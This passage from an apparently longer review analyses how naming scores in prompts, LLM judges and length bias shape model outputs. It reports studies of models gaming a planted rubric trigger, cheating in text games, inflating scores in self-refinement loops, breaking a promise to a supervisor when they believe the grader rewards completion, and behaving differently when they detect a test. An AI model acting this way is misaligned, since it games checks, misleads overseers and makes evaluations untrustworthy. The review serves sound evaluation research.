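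A stated score can also tell a model how costly each kind of mistake is. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) includes problems with impossible specifications. One of its prompts awards a point for a correct answer, deducts nine for a wrong one and gives zero for "cannot solve". If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns on average

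$$p - 9(1-p) = 10p - 9$$

which is positive only when $p$ exceeds 0.9. The request alone would not have told the model to be so cautious.

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), one prompt tells the model that squared error will determine the score for its probability estimates. If the model believes that an event has probability $p$ and reports $q$, its expected loss is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$$

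which is smallest when $q = p$. Honest reporting earns the best expected score, so naming this metric gives the model no reason to distort its answer. ROUGE-L offers no such guarantee. The best-scoring summary is the reference itself, which the model cannot see, and a model that wants a high score has to guess the reference's wording. Copying phrases from the article is a sensible guess, whether or not those phrases make the best summary.

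### Exam-style wording

Some prompts suggest that the output will be graded but add little about the task. *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?* (Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of presenting the same tasks to GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI. The exam version used rubric-like headings and asked the model to show its work. The everyday version was casual and asked only for the answer. The model ran at medium and high reasoning effort, and programs scored its outputs. The table gives the change from everyday to exam wording, with medium effort first.

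| Task | Runs per cell | Change in reasoning length or format | Change in correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 50 | 363 and 296 characters longer | +2 and +12 points |
| Arithmetic, "your reasoning will be reviewed" | 24 | about 1,300 and 1,100 characters longer | −4 and +8 points |
| Arithmetic, exam headings in Urdu | 24 | 493 and 145 characters longer | +8 and −13 points |
| Code repair | 19 | correct format up 26 points at high effort | no change in content checks |

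The largest gain in accuracy, 12 points, is six answers out of 50, and the changes in the 24-run cells are one to three answers each. Chance could explain all of these differences. In the code task, the exam prompts made the model more likely to return a single block of code without commentary, but its repairs passed the content checks no more often. These checks look for expected patterns in the code and do not run it.

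In the first arithmetic comparison, the share of responses that contained only a number fell by about 40 percentage points under exam wording. Ahmed and colleagues interpret this drop and the longer reasoning as signs that the model recognises a test. But one prompt asked for steps and the other for a bare answer, which explains part of the difference. The Urdu comparison changed the language as well as the framing. The study therefore supports a narrower conclusion, that asking for visible reasoning and tidy formatting produces more of both but doesn't reliably improve the answers, at least with this model.

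Another of its comparisons comes closer to telling the model how it will be scored. Two prompts set the same arithmetic problems, but one praised caution and the other praised confident, concise answers. At medium effort, the model got 15 of 24 right with either prompt. At high effort, it got 19 right when the prompt praised caution and 16 when it praised confidence. The model gave eight wrong answers without any sign of doubt when the prompt praised confidence, and four when it praised caution. The samples are tiny, but the direction makes sense, since a grader's attitude to risk is a guide to when to hedge but doesn't help with the arithmetic.

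The citation task shows how much a score can depend on the scoring rule. In the exam version, the model had to give exactly three DOIs (permanent identifiers for publications), and it did so in 25% to 35% of cases. In the everyday version, it could admit uncertainty instead. About three-quarters of its responses contained no citation, yet the set received a perfect score under the lenient rule.

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested the effect of mentioning an evaluation more carefully by changing a single clause, which described a request as part of a safety evaluation, a message from a live user or a standalone request. OLMo-3-Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, refused 59% of the time when the clause mentioned an evaluation and 48% when it said that the request stood alone. Three other models tended in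 the opposite direction, refusing less often in an evaluation than with a live user. The pilot used only 20 requests and measured refusals rather than writing quality, and the contrast between model families largely disappeared with a different judge model. Still, developers have little reason to expect a mention of testing to affect every model alike.

### Asking for high ratings

To get good and bad summaries for testing LLM judges, Hada, Gumma and colleagues (2024), in *METAL*, had GPT-4 summarise news articles in ten languages under two prompts. One prompt asked for a summary that would rate highly on five metrics. The other told the model to act as an adversary and write one that would rate poorly on all five. The researchers kept one summary per article, chosen at random, and three native speakers rated each. The table converts their counts to percentages.

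| Native speakers' combined rating | Prompt asked for high ratings (480 summaries) | Prompt asked for low ratings (520 summaries) |
|---|---|---|
| Captures the key information: good | 55% | 43% |
| Captures the key information: bad | 26% | 39% |
| General quality of the text: good | 62% | 55% |
| Natural use of the language: good | 65% | 62% |
| Contains unsupported claims | 27% | 30% |
| Contains offensive or harmful content | 5% | 5% |

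Even an explicit request for bad work had only a modest effect. Relative to their number, the "bad" summaries received slightly fewer top marks for language than the "good" ones. Hada and colleagues find it surprising that the "bad" summaries received more in total, but there were 40 more of them. More troublingly, over a quarter of the summaries written to rate highly contained claims the article did not support. The prompt named hallucination as one of the five metrics, but that was not enough to prevent it.

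The experiment had no neutral prompt, so it can't show whether asking for high ratings helped. If a neutral prompt would have scored between the two columns, asking for high ratings added at most 12 points on key information. The true gain may be smaller, because Hada and colleagues used a more random setting for the bad summaries after finding that GPT-4 did not write badly without it. A small benefit would fit *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, where a prompt with explicit quality criteria brought the models only slightly closer to human writers. Current models follow instructions better than GPT-4 did in 2024, which could make the effect larger in either direction.

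### When the stated score and the request disagree

A flawed criterion can do more damage when the model can read it. In *Specification Self-Correction*, Gallego (2025) gave five models creative writing tasks, such as a film review that concentrates on the photography, and a detailed rubric for style. The rubric had a snippet of code hidden in it that would give the maximum score to any text with a particular, irrelevant word. The word appeared in 36% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's texts, 71% of o3-mini's and between 57% and 67% of the other three models'. When Gallego added an instruction not to game the rubric, the rates fell to between 19% and 62%.

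A different remedy worked much better. The model wrote a text, explained why it deserved a high score, rewrote the rubric using the text and the explanation, and then started again with the new rubric. The word then appeared in at most 8% of any model's texts. An LLM judge using the clean rubric gave the final texts an average score of 0.60, compared with 0.51 for the first ones. Some of this increase may have come from the rewritten rubric being clearer, not just from the trap being removed.

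Whether including the word counts as gaming is debatable, because the snippet came with the developer's instructions and one odd word does very little harm to a film review. The result mainly shows how readily models act on a stated score, which is reason enough to check a rubric before pasting it into a prompt.

Warnings also only partly stop models from cheating in more obvious ways. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in text games with built-in opportunities to cheat. Instructions to obey the rules reduced cheating but did not end it, and most models cheated more as the games got harder.

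Training may explain part of this readiness. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents about what the grader rewards, then gave them a coding task in which finishing meant breaking a promise to a supervisor. More training had made the model more sensitive to its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time after training on documents in which it rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

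Højmark and colleagues kept the grader's preferences out of the prompt because a capable model might take them for a test. Their selected transcripts show that models can react to a stated preference in opposite ways. In one, the user asks for an odd number, but attached data states that the grader rewards even ones, and the model follows the grader's preference. In another, GPT-5.5 recognises a similar conflict as a test and follows the user's request. A developer who writes "maximise your ROUGE-L score" could get either reaction, or neither. The versions of o3 they studied also lack the safety training of released products.

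An instruction can raise a model's score without mentioning the metric. *Asking Earns Nothing* (2026) examines a benchmark of tool use whose scoring gives a model no credit for asking about missing information. The researchers added a sentence to the prompt urging GPT-5.4 to act. The model then acted on 97.8% of complete requests, up from 83.4%, but when something essential was missing, it correctly held back only 65.9% of the time, down from 78.0%. The overall accuracy of its decisions rose by just 1.1 points, which is within the margin of error, yet its benchmark score went up. Part of that rise was useful, because the model had sometimes stopped after receiving the answer to a question it had asked, and the added sentence kept it going. The same sentence would be a poor choice for a product in which acting on an incomplete request is harmful. Prompt optimisers can find such sentences by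 trial and error, as Wahi's did with the terms the judge rewarded.

### Revising against a score

Telling a model its score after each draft and asking it to do better puts repeated pressure on it to raise that score. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 23 college application essays. The same model acted as author and judge, with a rubric in both roles that covered grammar, depth, detail and style. The judge scored each draft from 1 to 10 and suggested changes, and the author revised the essay five times. Three people then rated each version by the same rubric, without seeing the conversation or any other version of that essay.

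With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Human scores for grammar kept rising, as the judge's did, but those for depth, detail and style levelled off or declined. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were also too high, but the human scores were rising by the end.

Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and judge shared blind spots because they were the same model. But in one of their controls, a copy of the judge with the same rubric and no record of earlier drafts gave scores close to the human ones, although it would have had the same blind spots. The inflation seems to come from the shared conversation, perhaps because the judge gave credit for following its own advice. The gap between the judge's scores and the human ones also became statistically insignificant when the author and judge could see different numbers of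 earlier drafts. A developer can therefore remove much of the inflation by having a fresh judge score each draft, but this would not make the essays better.

Another 2024 study, *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* by Alexander Pan, Erik Jones and colleagues, found a different kind of damage. According to Jane Pan and colleagues, a model repeatedly revised tweets to make them more engaging, and the tweets also became more toxic. The score may have measured engagement accurately, but it did not include toxicity, so the first view would predict this harm.

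More recent work suggests that the content of the feedback matters more than the number of rounds. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had a model revise its answers to IFEval, the benchmark of checkable requirements that Singhal and colleagues also used. The first answers met 84% of the requirements. When the model revised using feedback from a judge that had not seen the task, this fell to 70%, dropping with each round. The figure was 87% when the model was only told to revise, and 90% when it was given an exact list of the requirements it had failed.

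The damage was nearly as great when the judge saw the user's request without the specific requirements as when it had not seen the task at all. The same happened on question answering when the judge saw the question but not the source material, while on arithmetic the loss was small enough to be chance. ROUGE-L and brevity scores also leave out the user's other requirements, so feedback such as "shorter, and closer to the expected wording" could lead a model to drop a required warning. However, Kumar and colleagues did not test such scores, and even perfect feedback beat a plain request to revise by only three points.

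### The missing test of ROUGE-L and brevity

A search found no controlled experiment that names both ROUGE-L and brevity in the prompt. Li and colleagues come closest, but they used the two scores to choose between prompts and did not test the effect of telling the summariser about them.

The way a prompt joins two demands can affect which one prevails, so testing each metric separately would not answer the question. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) gave models conflicting instructions of equal authority and varied how the prompt presented them. Models more often kept the demands separate in their output when the prompt described two personas, while one demand more often dominated when the prompt fused them into a single trait. The researchers measured the change on a scale from 0, for an identical mix of responses, to 1, for no overlap. Different ways of framing the conflict produced an average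 difference of 0.283, compared with 0.032 for paraphrases.

A useful experiment would start with four prompts for the same set of articles: a plain request for a summary, one that names ROUGE-L, one that names the brevity score, and one that names both. People who had read the article but not the prompt would mark each summary for false statements and missing key points. If $Y$ is the share of summaries with a false statement, the effect peculiar to the combination is

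$$I = Y_{\text{both}} - Y_{\text{ROUGE}} - Y_{\text{brevity}} + Y_{\text{plain}}$$

Suppose that 10% of summaries contain a false statement when the prompt is the plain request, 12% when it also names ROUGE-L, 13% when it names brevity and 22% when it names both. Then $I$ is 7 percentage points, an increase that we would not find by testing each metric separately.

Two further controls would be needed. The first would state the same demands in ordinary language, such as "use at most ten words, because this will appear on a phone". A brevity score contains a length limit, and only this comparison can separate the effect of the limit from the effect of mentioning a score. The second would include several paraphrases of every prompt, so that the result doesn't depend on one unlucky wording.

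The samples would also have to be much larger than those of Ahmed and colleagues. If two prompts led to different verdicts on 15% of articles, a study would need about 470 articles for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point rise in false summaries. Measuring $I$ to the same precision would require more articles.

The results would help to separate the three views. If naming ROUGE-L raised both the score and the number of false summaries, but asking in ordinary language for a complete and accurate summary did not, the metric itself would be at fault, as the second view holds. If false summaries appeared only when a prompt made both demands, and changed with how the prompt joined them, that would support the third view's emphasis on wording. If people found the summaries equally accurate under every prompt, differing only in length and detail, the developer would face the kind of trade-off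 the first view describes.

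## When longer text scores higher

Writing more is probably the commonest way to raise one score at the expense of another. A short instruction such as "include more detail" lengthens the output on any topic, and almost every automatic score responds to length. A longer summary tends to gain coverage, lose brevity and please an LLM judge. Whether it also helps the reader depends on what the extra words contain. (Prompts often grow during optimisation too, but a short prompt can produce long outputs and a long prompt short ones.)

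### ROUGE and the price of an extra word

Adding words to a summary can't shorten its longest common subsequence with the reference, so it can raise ROUGE-L recall but never lower it. A tool that returned the whole article would score at least as high on recall as any summary made by deleting parts of it. Rudd and colleagues warn that recall may not penalise an overlong summary, while precision favours a concise one even if it misses relevant details.

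F1 combines the two, and padding lowers precision, so F1 may seem to protect against padding. The protection is weaker than it looks. Write $l$ for the length of the match, $c$ for the length of the output and $r$ for the length of the reference. Precision is $l/c$ and recall is $l/r$, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \frac{l}{c} \cdot \frac{l}{r}}{\frac{l}{c} + \frac{l}{r}} = \frac{2l}{c+r}$$

Now add $k$ words, of which $m$ extend the match. The score rises if

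$$\frac{2(l+m)}{c+r+k} > \frac{2l}{c+r}, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad \frac{m}{k} > \frac{l}{c+r} = \frac{F_1}{2}$$

Adding words therefore raises the score whenever the share of them that match the reference is more than half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.2, more than one in ten of the added words must match. The table shows this for a 25-word summary that shares five words with a 25-word reference.

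| Summary | Match | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 25 words | 5 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 20 words added, 1 matches | 6 | 0.133 | 0.240 | 0.171 |
| 20 words added, 2 match | 7 | 0.156 | 0.280 | 0.200 |
| 20 words added, 3 match | 8 | 0.178 | 0.320 | 0.229 |

In the last row, F1 is higher even though 17 of the 20 new words match nothing and precision has fallen. Matches are also easy to get, because ROUGE-L counts "the" as much as a name. In the bridge example, "the council approved the bridge" scores 0.667. Adding "after a meeting" raises this to 0.778, because "after" and "a" both occur in the reference. The addition tells the reader almost nothing, and the coverage score stays at one point out of three.

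The incentive to lengthen summaries is strongest when scores are low. The prompts that Li and colleagues selected for XSum averaged about 0.15, and at that level extra words would raise F1 if one in 13 matched the reference. As F1 rises, a larger share of the added words must match to raise it further. Recall can't exceed 1, so a summary three times as long as its reference can't score above 0.5. An optimiser that maximises F1 would therefore stop lengthening the summaries once too few of the added words matched. If the summaries were already past that point, shortening them would improve both ROUGE-L and brevity, so the two scores would not conflict.

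A developer can make padding more expensive by giving precision more weight. The general score, of which F1 is the case $\beta = 1$, is

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,l}{\beta^2 r + c}$$

and added words raise it when their match rate exceeds $F_\beta/(1+\beta^2)$. With $\beta = 0.5$, the required rate is four-fifths of the current score instead of half. The last summary in the table would then fall from 0.200 to 0.195.

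### Listing more points

Coverage scored with a plain checklist behaves like recall, because the checklist doesn't penalise extra content. Rudd and colleagues suggest that test cases record the "expected information", meaning the terms, steps or fields that a response must contain. A score that only counts those items encourages the model to list everything that might be among them. When researchers rewarded a critique-writing model for recall, it wrote too many critiques for the same reason.

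Scoring precision as well as recall penalises wrong guesses, but guessing can still raise the score. Suppose an output states ten points, four of which are on a checklist of ten, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.4. If the model then adds ten more points, three of which are on the list, F1 rises to 14/30, or 0.467, although seven of the additions were not required. In a summary, those seven might be harmless background. In medical advice, they might be unnecessary tests, which a developer would have to penalise directly.

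### What a brevity score rewards instead

A brevity score counters padding by deducting a fixed amount for each word between its lower and upper limits. With limits of 5 and 25 words, the deduction is 0.05 per word. But a necessary word lowers the score as much as a useless one, so the score also rewards leaving out necessary words.

The fragment "the council approved the new" leaves out what the council approved. All five of its words match, so it gets 0.667 on ROUGE-L and 1 on brevity, the same as "the council approved the bridge". Whether it beats the full ten-word reference sentence depends on the limits. The table gives the average of ROUGE-L and brevity under three settings.

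| Lower and upper limit | Five-word fragment | Full ten-word sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 25 words | 0.833 | 0.875 |
| 5 and 15 words | 0.833 | 0.750 |
| 10 and 15 words | 0.833 | 1.000 |

Lowering the upper limit from 25 to 15 makes the fragment score higher. Raising the lower limit to 10 makes the full sentence score higher again, because shortening it further doesn't raise its score. The lower limit should therefore be about the length of an adequate answer.

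The distance between the brevity score's limits also matters, because one more matching word raises F1 by $(2-F_1)/(c+r+1)$, which shrinks as the texts get longer. For a 50-word summary with a 50-word reference and an F1 of 0.3, the gain is about 0.017. If F1 and brevity have equal weights, adding even a matching word to that summary lowers the combined score when the limits are less than about 60 words apart. Limits that work for one-sentence summaries could therefore favour leaving content out of longer ones. Li and colleagues give the formula for their brevity score but not the values of its limits, so we can't tell how strongly it encouraged omission.

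Every summary over the upper limit scores zero, so shortening one doesn't raise its score unless it comes within the limit. If the limit is 25 words, changing a prompt so that its summaries shrink from 60 words to 30 leaves the score at zero.

The designers of BLEU, the translation metric, added a "brevity penalty" for translations shorter than the reference because BLEU measures precision, which a very short output can maximise by including only safe words. A summariser under pressure to be brief may need a similar penalty.

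A search found no study that counts fragments and omissions when outputs are scored for brevity, or that tracks ROUGE F1 and coverage as a model pads its summaries. The formulas show what an optimiser could gain, but not how often optimisers find these gains in practice.

### How strongly judges favour length

An LLM judge has no formula that shows how length affects its scores, so researchers have to measure the effect. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 judges with human annotators on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. People often prefer longer answers too, so the gap between judges and people is more informative than the judges' raw preference. On average, the judges chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons and people did so in 60.2%. Ten of the 12 judges favoured length more than people did, with the largest gap being 11.3 percentage points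 for GPT-4o-mini, compared with only 2.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The excess depended on how much the two answers differed in length. For overall quality, it was −0.2 points when the lengths differed by less than 25%, and 9.1 points when one answer was at least twice as long as the other. A prompt edit that adds a few words to the output may therefore gain little from a judge, but one that doubles the output could gain a lot. When annotators called a pair a tie and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time. Mikhailov and colleagues caution that length and content vary together in these pairs. The human baseline is also uncertain, because only one annotator labelled each pair and a second person reviewed the label.

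Length is also strongly associated with higher scores from newer judges. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers to each. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better and a score 0.59 points higher on a scale from 0 to 5, after controlling for the model that wrote it and its position in the list. In simulated consultations, the improvement in rank was between 1.66 and 3 places. But completeness was one of the five criteria, and longer answers may have been more complete. The physicians' review was unfinished, so we don't know whether doctors would also have preferred the longer answers.

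In *Reliability without Validity*, a large study, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found that length had almost no effect on judges' verdicts. They tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a standard set of paired answers. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They conclude that verbosity deserves less attention in standard pairwise comparisons, but they used a single rubric and don't claim that the problem is solved. A raw correlation also doesn't separate useful length from useless length, so if a judge rewards extra content in some pairs and marks down rambling in others, the two effects can cancel out.

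To separate the two, Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, used 50 pairs of answers in which the longer one elaborated on the shorter one, at nearly three times the length, but added no new facts. An impartial judge would call these ties. Soumik subtracted the share of verdicts for the shorter answer from the share for the longer one, so a positive score means a preference for padding. Three older judges appear in all three studies.

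| Judge | Norman and colleagues: correlation of length and verdict | Mikhailov and colleagues: excess over people | Soumik: preference for padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001 | 9.9 points | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.003 | 2.8 points | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.004 | 6.6 points | −0.12 |

Claude Sonnet 4 chose the longer of two ordinary answers more often than people did, but slightly preferred unpadded answers to padded ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the longer ordinary answer about as often as people did, but strongly favoured padding. A judge's choices between ordinary answers are therefore a poor guide to how an optimiser could exploit it with filler. The other two judges in Soumik's test, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o, scored +0.24 and −0.04.

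These scores come from few pairs, and Claude's −0.12 is a net difference of six pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the filler, which may have led the two Gemini judges to favour it. Ansari and colleagues found that judges tend to favour answers from their own model family, even when the answers aren't labelled by author. That preference can't explain Llama's score, which was the highest.

A judge's consistent preference for longer text may do little harm when the purpose is to rank models. *AudioJudge* (2025) found that when people had rated two spoken answers equal, every judge model tested favoured the longer one. The ranking of the systems hardly changed, because such ties made up only about 20% of the data and the preference did not help any particular system. The same preference can do more harm in prompt optimisation, because the optimiser compares versions of similar quality, where a small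 preference can decide the winner, and it can make one version consistently longer.

### Length-controlled win rates

The best-known correction comes from AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins, so a model could improve its position by writing at greater length. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) proposed estimating how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. In simplified form, a regression fits the judge's verdicts with

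$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\bigl(\theta + \phi\, g(\Delta L) + \gamma_x\bigr)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The term $\theta$ is the model's advantage over the baseline, $\Delta L$ is the difference in length and $\gamma_x$ reflects the particular instruction. The function $g$ is zero when the lengths are equal. After fitting the regression, the program removes the length term and recalculates the win rate. If the length term is 0.4 and the other terms sum to zero, the model wins 60% of comparisons before the correction and 50% after it.

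According to *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), the correction made the benchmark harder to manipulate through verbosity and brought its rankings closer to those of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. But the result still depended on length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) varied the length a model was told to aim for, and the model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29%. Some of that variation may be legitimate, because a model that has to write too little may leave out something important.

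The correction also needs answers of varied length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that if a model's answers are always longer than the baseline's, the data can't show how good its shorter answers would be. The regression's estimate is then an extrapolation. An optimiser's new prompt could easily cause this by making every summary longer than before. The paper suggests asking the model for shorter or longer answers. A developer could likewise run the old and new prompts at the same two or three lengths.

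### When the extra words deserve credit

Answers are often longer because they contain more, so removing all credit for length can penalise real content. If a medical answer is twice the usual length because it includes a warning about drug interactions, a regression may attribute the judge's preference to length and subtract it. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* divides a win rate into desirability, which covers qualities such as correctness that don't depend on length, and information mass, the amount of information in the response. Its experiments indicate that length affects verdicts through information mass. Its remedy, AdapAlpaca, compares answers of similar length, which avoids the need to estimate a length effect but can't show whether a longer answer would have been worth reading.

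Overcorrection also occurs in practice. *One Bias After Another* (2026) examined reward models, which are trained to score outputs. It found that some models trained on data chosen to eliminate a preference for verbosity could score concise wrong answers above correct ones. Such a scorer would reward an optimiser for cutting too much.

Soumik's second test checks whether judges reward completeness by pairing 25 full answers with versions cut to about 40% of their length. Each of the five judges preferred the full answer in 88% to 100% of cases. Claude and GPT-4o did not favour padding, so their results are good evidence that they reward content. The results for the other three are ambiguous, since a judge that favoured length alone would make the same choices.

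Resolving that ambiguity requires cases in which the shorter answer is better. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) pairs correct short answers with incorrect long ones, and correct long answers with incorrect short ones. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) turns the comparison into a single number:

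$$LB = \text{Acc}_{\text{better answer longer}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{better answer shorter}}$$

A judge that is right 90% of the time when the better answer is longer and 60% when it is shorter has a length bias of 0.30. A judge that overcorrects for length gets a negative value. Unlike a raw correlation with length, this measure doesn't count a judge's preference for long answers as bias when those answers are better.

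Another approach tests the text for redundancy instead of testing the judge. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* describes ConCISE, a measure that produces compressed versions of an answer and has a model check that they keep the meaning. If half the words can be removed without losing meaning, those words were padding. Ansari and colleagues mention a more direct test of the judge, in which Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues paired long clinical answers with unrelated questions. The answers still received high scores, which the information in them could not justify.

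Extra information can itself mislead a judge. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* found that models judging answers about images tend to prefer the more informative answer even when it is wrong. Their accuracy was above 65% when informativeness pointed to the wrong answer in 32% of cases, but only slightly better than guessing when it did so in half. A test of the bridge summariser's judge would therefore need false detail as well as filler. It could compare the five-word summary "the council approved the bridge" with three ten-word versions:

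- **Filler:** "the council approved the bridge in a decision it made"
- **True detail:** "the council approved the new bridge after a long debate"
- **False detail:** "the council approved the new bridge after a brief debate"

A judge that scores a summary higher when filler is added is rewarding length. If it scores the summary with an added true detail no higher than the one with filler, it is ignoring the added information. If it scores a false detail as highly as a true one, it is not checking the summary against the article.

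## Do better scorers, or more of them, stop the gaming?

A developer whose judge fails one of these tests can look for a better one. Researchers have been replacing flawed scorers for almost a decade, and each replacement has removed some of the worst faults of its predecessor. If they eventually produce a scorer that an optimiser cannot exploit, the problem described by the second view is only temporary.

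### From ROUGE-L to human preferences

Researchers optimised ROUGE through training before they could do so through prompts. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained one version of a news summariser to imitate reference summaries word by word. They trained another by reinforcement learning, which made a trial summary more likely if it beat the model's default summary on ROUGE. The first version scored 35.49 on ROUGE-L and the second scored 39.08 (these studies multiply the score by 100). But people rated the second version lower than the first, as Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019) recount in *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*. People gave the best ratings to a version trained on a mixture of both objectives, which scored 36.90.

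Scialom and colleagues repeated the experiment with a newer model and added a score based on question answering. A program removes a name from a sentence in the article, and a second model predicts it from the summary alone. The summary scores well if that model predicts the right name with high confidence. The researchers combined two variants of this score with ROUGE-L, using either equal weights or weights fitted to human ratings of earlier summaries. Three people then rated the new summaries of 50 articles from 1 to 10.

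| Reward used in training | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 37.44 | 7.07 | 5.82 |
| ROUGE-L | 41.60 | 2.14 | 5.48 |
| ROUGE-L and question answering, equal weights | 38.33 | 5.94 | 6.34 |
| ROUGE-L and question answering, fitted weights | 37.94 | 6.96 | 6.21 |
| (Human-written references) | – | 7.27 | 7.40 |

Training on ROUGE-L alone often produced summaries that began sensibly but ended in meaningless phrases. With the fitted weights, relevance improved and readability hardly changed, so a better scorer reduced the damage.

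Tests on existing summaries had given little warning of this. ROUGE-L had a correlation of only 0.13 with readability, and even the best question-answering score reached only 0.33. The fitted score was also nearly identical for the models trained with equal and fitted weights, at 136.43 and 136.40, although readers found one a full point more readable than the other.

The table may exaggerate the advantage of the combined scores. Training with those scores gave the reward a weight of 0.5 and imitation the rest. The paper doesn't give the reward's weight for training with ROUGE-L alone. If it was close to 1, as in Paulus and colleagues' mixture, some of the damage came from the heavier weight on the reward.

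Pasunuru and Bansal (2018), in *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, combined three rewards when training a model: one for its ROUGE score, one for including important content and one for statements that follow from the reference text. People rated its summaries as more relevant and readable than those of an earlier model. The earlier model was not trained on ROUGE alone, so the comparison can't show whether the extra rewards prevented gaming.

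Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, based their scores on people's choices instead of a formula. They showed raters pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, trained a reward model to predict which one the raters would prefer, and then trained a summariser to score highly on the reward model. People preferred its summaries to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only by imitation. Longer summaries explain part of the gain, but a larger version still won about 65% of comparisons after correcting for length. The paper also reports that people judged summaries optimised for the reward model to be better than those optimised for ROUGE.

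Even so, the researchers did not let the reward model guide training alone. The full reward for a summary $y$ of a post $x$ was

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi$ is the probability that the summariser produces $y$, and $\pi_0$ is the probability before this training began. If $\beta$ were 0.1, a summary that had become 100 times as likely would lose 0.46 points. One purpose of the penalty was to keep the summaries similar to those on which the reward model had learned, since its scores might mean little elsewhere.

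### Rewriting the judge's instructions

An LLM judge needs no training, so editing its prompt is the easiest way to improve it. Over six rounds, Wahi revised the prompt for the judge that rates code repositories from 1 to 5. The table converts the reported percentages to counts.

| Round | Change | Ratings that matched exactly, out of 54 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 | 0.67 |
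| 2 | Stricter definitions of each score | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Cap on the score for one kind of memory leak | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step checks before rating | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Cap on the score for another kind of leak | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Explanation before the score | 28 | 0.57 |

Edits to the judge's instructions never raised exact agreement above its starting level of 46.3%. In the last round, Wahi kept the rubric unchanged and only required the judge to write its explanation before its score, and agreement reached 51.9%. When the score comes first, the explanation tends to justify the number already given.

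One case suggests why editing the rubric may achieve so little. A code library contained working passwords and silently discarded every error. The judge gave it 4 out of 5 and praised the error handling as defensive. It had identified the relevant code but misjudged it, so telling it to look more carefully would probably not have helped.

Wahi describes the final gain as 9.3 points, but measures it from the fifth round, which was the worst. By the end, the judge matched three more repositories than it had with the original prompt. The fall in average error makes a real improvement more likely, but one series of edits on 54 repositories can't show that better rubrics never help.

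Tuning a judge's prompt can create false confidence, just as tuning any other prompt can. After tuning, Wahi's judge agreed with the reference ratings on 12 of the 15 repositories used for calibration (80%), but the same prompt matched only 28 of the full 54. If those 28 include the original 12, it matched only 16 of the other 39 (41%). A model supplied the reference ratings for those 39, so errors in those ratings may explain some of the disagreement.

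### Asking about omissions

Telling a judge to look for a fault can make it report that fault more often without making the judge better at finding it. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* used two versions of each medical consultation note, one complete and one from which the researchers had deleted a single fact. The judges received the consultation transcript and one note at a time.

| Judge | Flagged notes with an omission | Flagged complete notes |
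|---|---|---|
| Asked only whether the note is accurate | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Asked whether it is accurate and complete | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| The same question, eight times | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Lists the transcript's facts, then checks each in the note | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Does both steps in a single call, with room to reason | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Suppose 100 of 1,000 notes lack an important fact. The judge in the second row would flag about 40 of those 100 and 286 complete notes, so one flag in eight would be correct. An optimiser that acted on these flags would mostly be changing complete notes. With the single-call method in the last row, about two flags in five would be correct.

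The researchers also used GEPA to improve the judges' prompts. With one rewritten prompt, a judge correctly ordered 5.2% more pairs of complete and incomplete notes on the cases used to accept the prompt, but 2.3% fewer on held-out cases. Another prompt gained 0.4% on held-out cases, far less than the variation between runs.

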